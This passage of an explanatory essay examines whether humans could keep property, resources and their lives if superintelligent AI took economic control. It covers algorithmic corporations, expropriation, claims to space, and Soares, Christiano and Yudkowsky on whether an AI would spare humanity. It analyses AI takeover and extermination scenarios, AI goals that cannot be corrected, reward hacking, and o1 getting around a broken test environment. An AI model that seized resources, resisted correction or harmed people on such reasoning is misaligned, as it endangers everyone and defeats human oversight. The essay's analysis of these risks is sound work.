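A superintelligence might win easily, which would make *p* close to 1 and *C* close to 0. Trade with humans might also be worth very little to it. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But the stronger party may gain even more by taking the weaker one's land. If a farm feeds a person who does one unit of work a day, and the same land could power a machine that does a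 thousand, AI systems that took the farm would lose at most one unit of work a day in trade and gain a thousand.

Only *L*, the cost that Hanson's argument relies on, could then protect humans. Suppose humans own 5 units and AI systems own 95. The AI systems would lose by seizing everything humans own if doing so made their property less secure and cut its value by more than about 5.3%. If humans owned only 0.1 of the 100 units, a loss of about 0.1% would be enough. Relative disempowerment could therefore make humans safer in one way, because AI systems would gain less by robbing them.

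This protection could be very weak, though, if AI systems could rob humans without making other AI systems fear for their own property. The United States, for example, kept a fairly reliable system of property law for some people while taking land from others. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over the land of the Cherokee Nation. The federal government still forced the Cherokee off that land a few years later, and thousands of them died. White Americans did not see this as a threat to their own farms, and many of them wanted the land.

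Retired people are a more hopeful example. They own a great deal, and younger people could easily overpower them, but few countries have considered taking everything they have. However, most workers have parents they love and expect to grow old themselves. An AI would have no human parents and would never expect to become human, so it could support a law against humans without fearing that the law would later apply to it.

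Humans could make *L* larger by mixing their property with that of AI systems. If thousands of companies had both human and AI shareholders, and had borrowed money against their shares, seizing the human-owned shares would disrupt many contracts between AI systems. But sufficiently capable AI systems might find a way to disentangle those contracts first. By Hanson's argument, they would have much less reason to avoid an orderly seizure than a chaotic one.

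### Companies that AI systems run

Property law can influence AI systems only if courts can identify which system broke it. An AI may copy itself, merge with other systems or disappear after finishing a job, and a court cannot usefully fine a program that no longer exists. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company to solve this problem, called an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own each A-corp, but AI systems would run it. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and defend itself in court.

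Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and a public registry would record what each of its AI agents may do. For example, a seller could check that an agent had permission to spend up to $10,000. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI systems that take significant actions in public to work through an A-corp. Market pressure would not be enough, because some people cannot check an AI system's registration before it harms them, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

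They expect A-corps to respond to fines even if nobody knows the goals of the AI systems inside them. An AI needs compute whatever its goals are, and a fine leaves it with less money to buy compute. So it has a reason to keep its A-corp from being fined, and to share control only with other AI systems that have the same goals. An A-corp that shares control carelessly will waste its money and go out of business.

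At first, an A-corp's human owners could take its profits or close it, so it would not be an autonomous AI owner. But they might gradually give up some of this power. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner could reward AI managers by letting them spend some of the company's assets on their own goals. If the managers invested these assets and the owner could not take them back, the managers would begin to build their own wealth.

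An AI could also end up without an owner by accident. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a program that writes a newsletter, sends it to subscribers and collects their payments. If the record of who owns the program were lost, it could carry on as before. Fagan also discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's case of an AI that creates another AI without anyone telling it to. Cowen suggests nobody would own the second one.

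If a government taxes only AI systems whose owners it can find, some people might formally give up ownership of their AI, keep using its services and pay no tax on what it earns. The law may already allow something similar for companies. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a person could set up an American limited liability company, write an agreement putting software in charge, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. Courts have not settled whether this would work, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise some organisations that people govern through software.

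Fagan wants the law to assign new owners to such systems. If people can trace an AI to its creator, the creator should usually own it. If they can't, the first person to break into its code and take control of it could become its owner, and the government could offer a bounty if owning the AI wasn't enough of an incentive. This might work well for an AI that runs a newsletter, but it would be much less effective against a superintelligence, which could probably protect its code from every human bounty hunter. Another AI might break in, but humans would then have to control that AI.

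Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps could come to control much of the economy, but reply that without them, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and people could vote to limit their size or keep them out of important industries. This is a good reason to prefer companies that are visible to the law over AI systems that hide their money. But it depends on governments still carrying out what people vote for, and if Tilly was right, governments may have less reason to do so once they no longer need the voters.

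Giving AI systems votes would threaten human control far more than giving them bank accounts. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every copy of an AI had one vote, most political power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest. Starting from a single copy, an AI that doubled in number every day would outnumber all eight billion humans in 33 days. They also see a dilemma in economic freedoms, because an AI that could pursue its goals openly might have less reason to deceive people or seize power, but would be in a stronger position if it ever decided to.

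### Whether people would resist

People might resist as this happened. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes matters worse, such as AI companies using their wealth to weaken regulation and then growing richer still. Many social processes instead counteract change. If AI companies became powerful enough to frighten people, voters might elect governments that broke them up.

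Jedlička thinks these scenarios treat technology as a force that develops by itself and drags society along. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also stresses that people act on what they expect. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could cause a sudden upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before superintelligence exists.

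Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, so Jedlička's criticism is too strong as he states it. They describe people using governments and culture to protect their economic power, and give reasons this might fail. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of those profits on changing laws and public opinion. Governments would fear falling behind other countries if they held AI back. But Jedlička is right that their scenario leaves very little room for resistance to succeed.

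Even the history of tobacco, one of their main examples of corporate influence, partly supports him. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, but campaigners, scientists and courts eventually weakened them. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with less than 12% in 2022. Resistance worked, but it took more than half a century, and the companies survived. People might have much less time to respond to AI.

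Expecting AI to displace people can also help bring that about. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and individuals will stop investing in human skills that they expect machines to take over, which will make the machines even more necessary. Tsimerman's decision to stop taking graduate students shows how this could happen in mathematics. If enough mathematicians did the same, fewer people would soon be able to question what the machines were doing, even if AI progress then stalled.

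Events in 2026 gave examples of both kinds of feedback. Congress blocked most of the Trump administration's planned cut to the NSF, but the Fields medallists who objected to the AI companies' goals had no such power over those companies. Even when OpenAI held back its Astra models in August, other models soon took up most of the hardware this freed.

These cases are reasonable evidence that people will use whatever power they have to resist changes they dislike. They aren't evidence of how well resistance would work later, because politicians in 2026 still needed voters and AI companies still needed human staff. If Jedlička is right that the biggest conflicts may come before superintelligence, people could still have that power when the conflicts happen, and they would then have a much better chance of protecting their rights than after machines had replaced them.

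### Who would own resources beyond Earth

Even if humans kept everything they own today, they could lose most of their share of resources as the economy spread into space, where almost nobody owns anything yet. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon, planets or asteroids as territory, but leaves unclear whether a company can keep what it mines. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own the material they extract. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China, the only countries that have launched people into space on their own rockets, have not ratified it.

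Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so a company that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would have about 2,200 times as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. Even if humans owned every field and power station on Earth, they would then hold a tiny share of the total energy supply.

MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that whoever gets to space first could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance. They compare this with Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and remains powerful today partly because of that land. In space, the leader might not have to attack anybody, because it could take what nobody else had reached without making anyone poorer in absolute terms.

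The same could happen with other stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that in less than a minute the Sun gives off enough energy to send ten billion one-kilogram probes, one for each galaxy we could reach, at 99% of the speed of light. Each probe would carry machinery to build a new civilisation. Whoever arrived first might be hard to remove, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and a cloud of dust around the star could destroy any ship approaching at that speed. The first division of the stars might therefore last indefinitely.

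People could agree on how to divide space before anyone can seize it. If they shared the Sun's output equally among eight billion people, each person would be entitled to about 2,400 times as much power as the whole world uses now. A patron could support a vast amount of mathematics with a single share. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a clear international rule would also make other countries more likely to stop an illegal grab while they still could. At that stage, anyone trying to claim an asteroid would need factories and launch sites on Earth, which governments can inspect and close.

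The agreement would be much harder to enforce once industry in space no longer needed supplies from Earth. A human owner could give orders to machines near the Sun and see within hours whether they had carried them out, but she would wait more than eight years for a reply from machines at the nearest star. If those machines had stopped sending her share of the energy to the uses she chose, she would still legally own it, but she would need other machines to travel more than four light years and enforce her claim.

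## Whether humans would survive losing control

The control argument ends by claiming that human life needs resources, so humans who can no longer redirect resources may not last. But losing control doesn't by itself kill anybody. Babies and patients in intensive care have no say over the resources that keep them alive, and they survive because somebody else wants them to. Humans as a whole could die after losing control in four main ways:

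- AI systems outbid them for land and energy.
- Firms stop supplying things that only humans need.
- Industry makes the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.
- An AI kills them deliberately.

Either of the first two would be absolute disempowerment, in which people can't get what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a booming economy in which people have plenty of virtual entertainment but struggle to afford necessities, because AI has lowered the price of thinking but not of land. They believe this kind of disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction.

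### Why trade does not guarantee a living

Economists often answer the fear that people will have nothing to sell with Ricardo's point about gains from trade, known as comparative advantage. Yudkowsky gives an example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Two imaginary countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

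| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its advantage is greater in buns. If it makes all 60 buns and 15 of the hot dogs, Sylvania can make the other 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, and both have what they wanted for less work.

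Humans and a superintelligence could gain from trade in the same way. But the example assumes that Sylvania's people will stay alive and keep their land whatever happens. It shows that they are better off trading than not trading, but not that they will earn enough to eat.

Suppose compute can do an hour of a person's work for 10 cents. No employer will pay her more than that, so she can earn at most $200 for 2,000 hours of work a year. The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day, or $1,095 a year. She could earn that much only if the compute that could replace her cost at least 55 cents an hour. At 10 cents an hour, she still gains from trade, but she may starve.

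The ten-cent wage is an assumption, and in Restrepo's model average wages stay far above it. Superintelligence might also make food so cheap that $200 would be plenty. Whether she can feed herself depends on her wage relative to the price of the land and energy used to produce her food.

The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size in a sunny place might generate 20 kilowatts on average, about 200 times the power a human body runs on. If electricity sells for 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, its output is worth nearly $8,800 a year. Someone with $200 could not afford rent anywhere near that much. But someone who owned the field could keep farming it, or lease half to an AI company and live on the rent.

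Buyers of energy would probably cover deserts with solar panels before they competed for good farmland, so that competition might come late or never. If it came, people who owned nothing and received no support would die. Humanity would die out this way only if the people who still owned land also lost or sold it.

### What happened to horses

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, according to US Department of Agriculture counts. Tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Comparative advantage still applied to horses, and the economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out in 2007 that there was always a wage low enough to keep them all employed, but that wage no longer covered their feed. Farmers bred fewer horses, sent many to slaughter and used the land that had grown their feed for other things.

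Horses, though, owned nothing and couldn't vote, go to court or decide whether to breed. A horse's owner received whatever it earned and decided whether it was worth feeding. A person with dividends or a basic income can survive even if nobody wants to hire her, and voters can demand a basic income. The comparison with horses is therefore a good guide to what might happen to humans who had already lost their property and political power, but it gives us no reason to think they will lose them.

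Humans could survive losing control if whoever controlled the resources liked having them around. Horses survived in a similar way. The United States had more than six million horses in the early 2020s, about twice as many as in 1960, largely because people enjoy riding them. A richer society could easily afford to keep animals it no longer needed.

### Supplies that only humans need

Machines don't need insulin, drinking water or bread. Kulveit and colleagues worry that as human consumers' share of the economy shrinks, producers may stop making resource-intensive goods for them. Prices would rise first, and some necessities would eventually become unavailable.

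People could hold a shrinking share of the economy and still be able to buy what they need to survive. Suppose an insulin factory costs $100 million a year to run and has a million customers, who each pay $100. If the rest of the economy grows a thousandfold and the factory's costs stay the same, its customers can still keep it open. But if AI firms bid up the price of power and equipment until the factory's costs rise tenfold, each customer has to pay $1,000. If half of them can't, the rest have to pay $2,000, and more drop out. Superintelligence might prevent this by making small-scale production much cheaper, but only if somebody used it for that.

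People could also lose everything at once if the AI stopped working. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) suggests that an AI might switch itself off, or alter itself to get its reward without doing its job. By then, people might be unable to run or repair the factories it had built. About half the world's population eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, so losing the fertiliser plants alone could kill billions. Some people could probably still live by farming as their ancestors did, unless they fought over what was left. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether humanity would survive.

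### Heat, pollution and deliberate killing

Industry could heat the Earth enough to kill people, even if they still owned land and had plenty of money. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Suppose energy use grows by 20% a year and the new energy comes from nuclear fusion, which adds heat to the planet. After about 35 years, waste heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 2.4%, or about 7°C, to get rid of the extra heat. Thirteen years later, waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight, and the Earth would be more than 50°C hotter than today.

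This simple calculation leaves out clouds, ice and much else. An AI could also avoid the problem by moving industry into space. But it might have no reason to do so if its machines worked well in the heat.

Growiec and Prettner model dangers of this kind with a hazard rate, *m*(*t*), which is the risk of extinction per year at time *t*. The chance that humans survive until time *t* is then:

*M*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*)

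In one version, the hazard rate is *ε* ln *C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive and *ε* sets how dangerous growth is. If *C* starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate *g*, the chance of surviving to time *t* is *M*(*t*) = exp(−*εgt*²/2). If *ε* is 0.01, a value chosen purely for illustration, and growth is 20% a year, the chance of survival is 90% after 10 years, 41% after 30 and 8% after 50. With growth of 1.75% a year, close to the historical rate, it is still 80% after 50 years.

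People who noticed such a danger could lower the hazard rate by spending more on safety. An AI could do the same if it let its goals be corrected. But if its goals became fixed before anyone discovered the danger, it might carry on as before. This is why Growiec and Prettner count an AI that starts out well-meaning but can't be corrected as a threat to survival.

An AI would need a motive to kill humans deliberately, but it wouldn't need to hate them. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI considers an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could compete with the first. Soares argues that killing everyone sounds much easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

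This motive would be strongest before humans lost control. Building a rival takes advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so an AI that already held the chip factories and power stations might not need to watch every person on Earth. It could let people keep their farms but make sure they had no data centres. But we can't be confident that it would choose this, because killing people might take less effort than guarding its factories against them.

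### How little it would cost to spare everyone

An AI that used all of the Sun's energy would give up very little by sparing humans. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts.

| What the AI would leave for humans | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| The power that human bodies run on | 2 × 10^−15 |
| As much energy as the world uses today | 5 × 10^−14 |
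| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10^−10 |

Christiano argued against Soares in an online exchange on the grounds that sparing people would take an AI few resources. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), he found it plausible that AI would be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. He argued that people kill cows for substantial gains but not for arbitrarily small ones. He thought humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. Even a trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough for it to spare us.

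A trillionth of the Sun's output is 380 terawatts, or nearly 48 kilowatts per person. That is about 19 times what the world uses now. If people had to grow all their food under lamps and only half a percent of the electricity ended up as food, feeding each person would take 20 kilowatts. A trillionth could therefore keep everyone alive, although leaving the Earth in natural sunlight would take about 450 times as much.

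In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that being able to spare something easily is no reason to give it away. He is answering a simpler claim than Christiano's. Some people who want AI development to speed up say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that reaches Earth, as a fraction of the Sun's output, to $77 out of the roughly $170 billion that the French businessman Bernard Arnault had. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. Humans could not simply buy the sunlight either. Arnault won't pay $77 for a biscuit if he can get one for less elsewhere, and a superintelligence could probably make better use of the sunlight than we could.

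Arnault has given large sums to charity, so someone who predicted that he would spare a little for other people would have been right. Yudkowsky's narrower point is that Arnault gives to causes he cares about, and that his wealth doesn't determine which ones.

A simple inequality shows how the two arguments fit together. An AI will spare humans if:

*w* > *c* + *b*

Here *w* is the value the AI places on human survival, *c* is what it would give up by sparing humans, and *b* is what it would gain by removing them as a threat. All three are fractions of the value of everything it has. If *w* is zero, even the smallest loss is too much, as Yudkowsky says. If *w* is a millionth and *b* is zero, the AI would give up less than a thousandth of what human survival is worth to it by leaving the Earth in sunlight.

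But even a small risk from humans can outweigh an AI's slight concern for them. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that humans will build a rival that takes half of what the AI has. Then *b* is five millionths, and an AI that values human survival at one millionth will kill everybody. The AI could reduce *b* by taking away humans' means to build a rival, so Christiano's argument is much more convincing for an AI that has already secured its position.

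The share of its resources that an AI would give up to spare humans, *c*, would also be far more than a billionth while industry remains on Earth, because farming takes up more than a third of the world's land. Besides sunlight, the AI might want Earth's matter to surround the Sun with solar collectors, since Earth contains about half the mass of the rocky planets. *c* would become small only once the AI had plenty of energy and matter from elsewhere.

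Nobody knows what *w* would be for a superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AI will pick up some kindness from people. A commenter under the 2024 post objects that human kindness ranges from Buddha's to Stalin's, and that many people care mainly about a small circle of people. An AI that inherited a little human kindness might care about a few particular humans and let the rest die. The post describes the dispute as unresolved.

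Yudkowsky also doubts that superintelligences would be content with few resources. He argues that a company whose AI was satisfied with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a way to start a new copy of the computer and have it output the secret file. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence. But o1 was pursuing one limited task, so the test only weakly supports the claim that such a system would try to take all of the Sun's energy.

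### Whether an economy would recover a negligible cost

Mathematicians and their friends had a similar disagreement in 2026, in the comments on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. One commenter proposed separating human value from economic output, since keeping people alive would cost practically nothing. Another replied that human existence is still a cost, "even if negligible", so any economy that optimises will be under pressure to wipe humans out to recover it, and to get around any fixed rule that protects them.

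A single AI that places no value on humans and can remove them without using any resources would do so for any gain, however small. But removing humans would probably take resources. Suppose sparing them uses 1 unit of resources a year, and the AI values each year 5% less than the one before. All the future savings from removing them are then worth about 20 units to it today, so it would leave humans alone if removing them took 30. An AI that discounted the future less might still remove them.

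The conclusion is much weaker if the pressure comes from competition. Suppose two equally rich AI owners each earn 20% a year and reinvest everything, except that one gives up 4.5 × 10^−10 of its return to leave the Earth in sunlight. The other would take about nine billion years to become twice as rich as the first, which is longer than the Sun will keep shining steadily. If sparing humans took 1% of the return, the doubling would take about 415 years. Competition would therefore threaten humans while sparing them took a significant share of the return, but would hardly threaten them once that share was tiny.

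The commenter proposes making human existence valuable within the economy itself. This could work if enough buyers wanted humans to exist. Humans are the most obvious such buyers, but they could buy only while they had money.

### Alive but not in charge

Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered humans to cattle on an industrial farm, which can neither understand nor influence the system they live in. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, so being useful to someone powerful can keep a species numerous without giving its members good lives.

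An AI that cared about humans might treat them far better. It might keep everyone healthy and comfortable but make every decision about resources itself. A defender of the control argument would then be right that humans had lost control, but wrong to expect them to die. Somebody might still fund mathematics, as a defender of the abundance argument expects, but premise 4 would be false of humans, because those who valued mathematics could only ask the AI to pay for it.

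Growiec and Prettner's best outcome, which they call "cornucopia", is a world of this kind. They argue that human decisions would be too slow for an economy growing at full speed, so the greatest abundance requires an AI takeover, which they expect to be irreversible. In their model, humans can be extremely rich only if they have already given up control to an AI whose goals include human flourishing.

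Even such an AI would have to choose how many people there should be. Suppose it has 10,000 units of resources, and each person's well-being is the square root of their share. With 100 people, each gets 100 units, so average well-being is 10 and the total is 1,000. With 10,000 people, the average is only 1 but the total is 10,000. An AI that maximised the total would choose the larger population, while one that maximised the average would choose the smaller. Growiec and Prettner note that keeping the population low could mean anything from birth control to killing people. An AI could follow a reasonable-sounding formula for human welfare and still do things that most people would reject.

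Its concern for humans might not last, either, because the AI would probably redesign itself or build successors. If each redesign had a 1% chance of losing this concern, the chance of it surviving 100 redesigns would be about 37%. Humans could notice and reverse a bad redesign only if they still had effective control. Without it, they might live comfortably for centuries and still be in danger.

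### What published estimates of the risk mean

Researchers often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe for humanity. Growiec and Prettner collect some of the answers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%, and a group of forecasters with strong records puts it at 0.38%. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10–25%. Christiano and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton give about 50%, and Yudkowsky gives more than 95%.

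These estimates are judgements, because no superintelligence has ever taken over and there is no record from which to calculate a rate. People also define "doom" differently and have different periods in mind. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average probability of 5% that humans would be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100, with AI responsible for about three percentage points of this. The forecast may be too low, because forecasters can't earn points for correctly predicting a disaster that kills everybody.

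Growiec and Prettner break the probability into four parts. *p*₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, and *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over. *p*₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and *p*₄ is the chance that goals which start out well can't be corrected later. Then:

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The chance of doom once AI has taken over is *p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃)*p*₄. The table gives this chance for four of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios. Growiec and Prettner chose the numbers to illustrate how people might reach the totals they have published, and warn readers not to attribute the numbers to any expert.

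| Scenario | Chance of a takeover | Chance of doom after a takeover | Overall chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every step | 25% | 75% | 19% |
| AI arrives but probably doesn't take over | 30% | 65% | 20% |
| AI probably takes over but is probably benign | 80% | 19% | 15% |
| AI probably doesn't arrive | 2% | 19% | 0.4% |

Two people who both say "about 20%" could therefore disagree widely about whether humans would survive losing control. Someone may give a very low figure only because they don't expect a takeover. "Doom" in this formula also includes permanent disempowerment, so even the third column is not an estimate of how likely humans are to die.

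How much of this risk is worth taking for wealth depends on how much people gain from becoming very rich. In one of Growiec and Prettner's formulas, well-being is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is again consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive. Someone with ten times the minimum has a well-being of 0.9, and unlimited wealth could raise it only to 1, so she should refuse unlimited wealth if it comes with more than a 10% risk of immediate death. If well-being is instead the logarithm of *C*, she should accept a risk of up to 75% to become a thousand times richer. Growiec and Prettner prefer formulas that put an upper limit on well-being, because these fit most estimates of how individuals treat risk.
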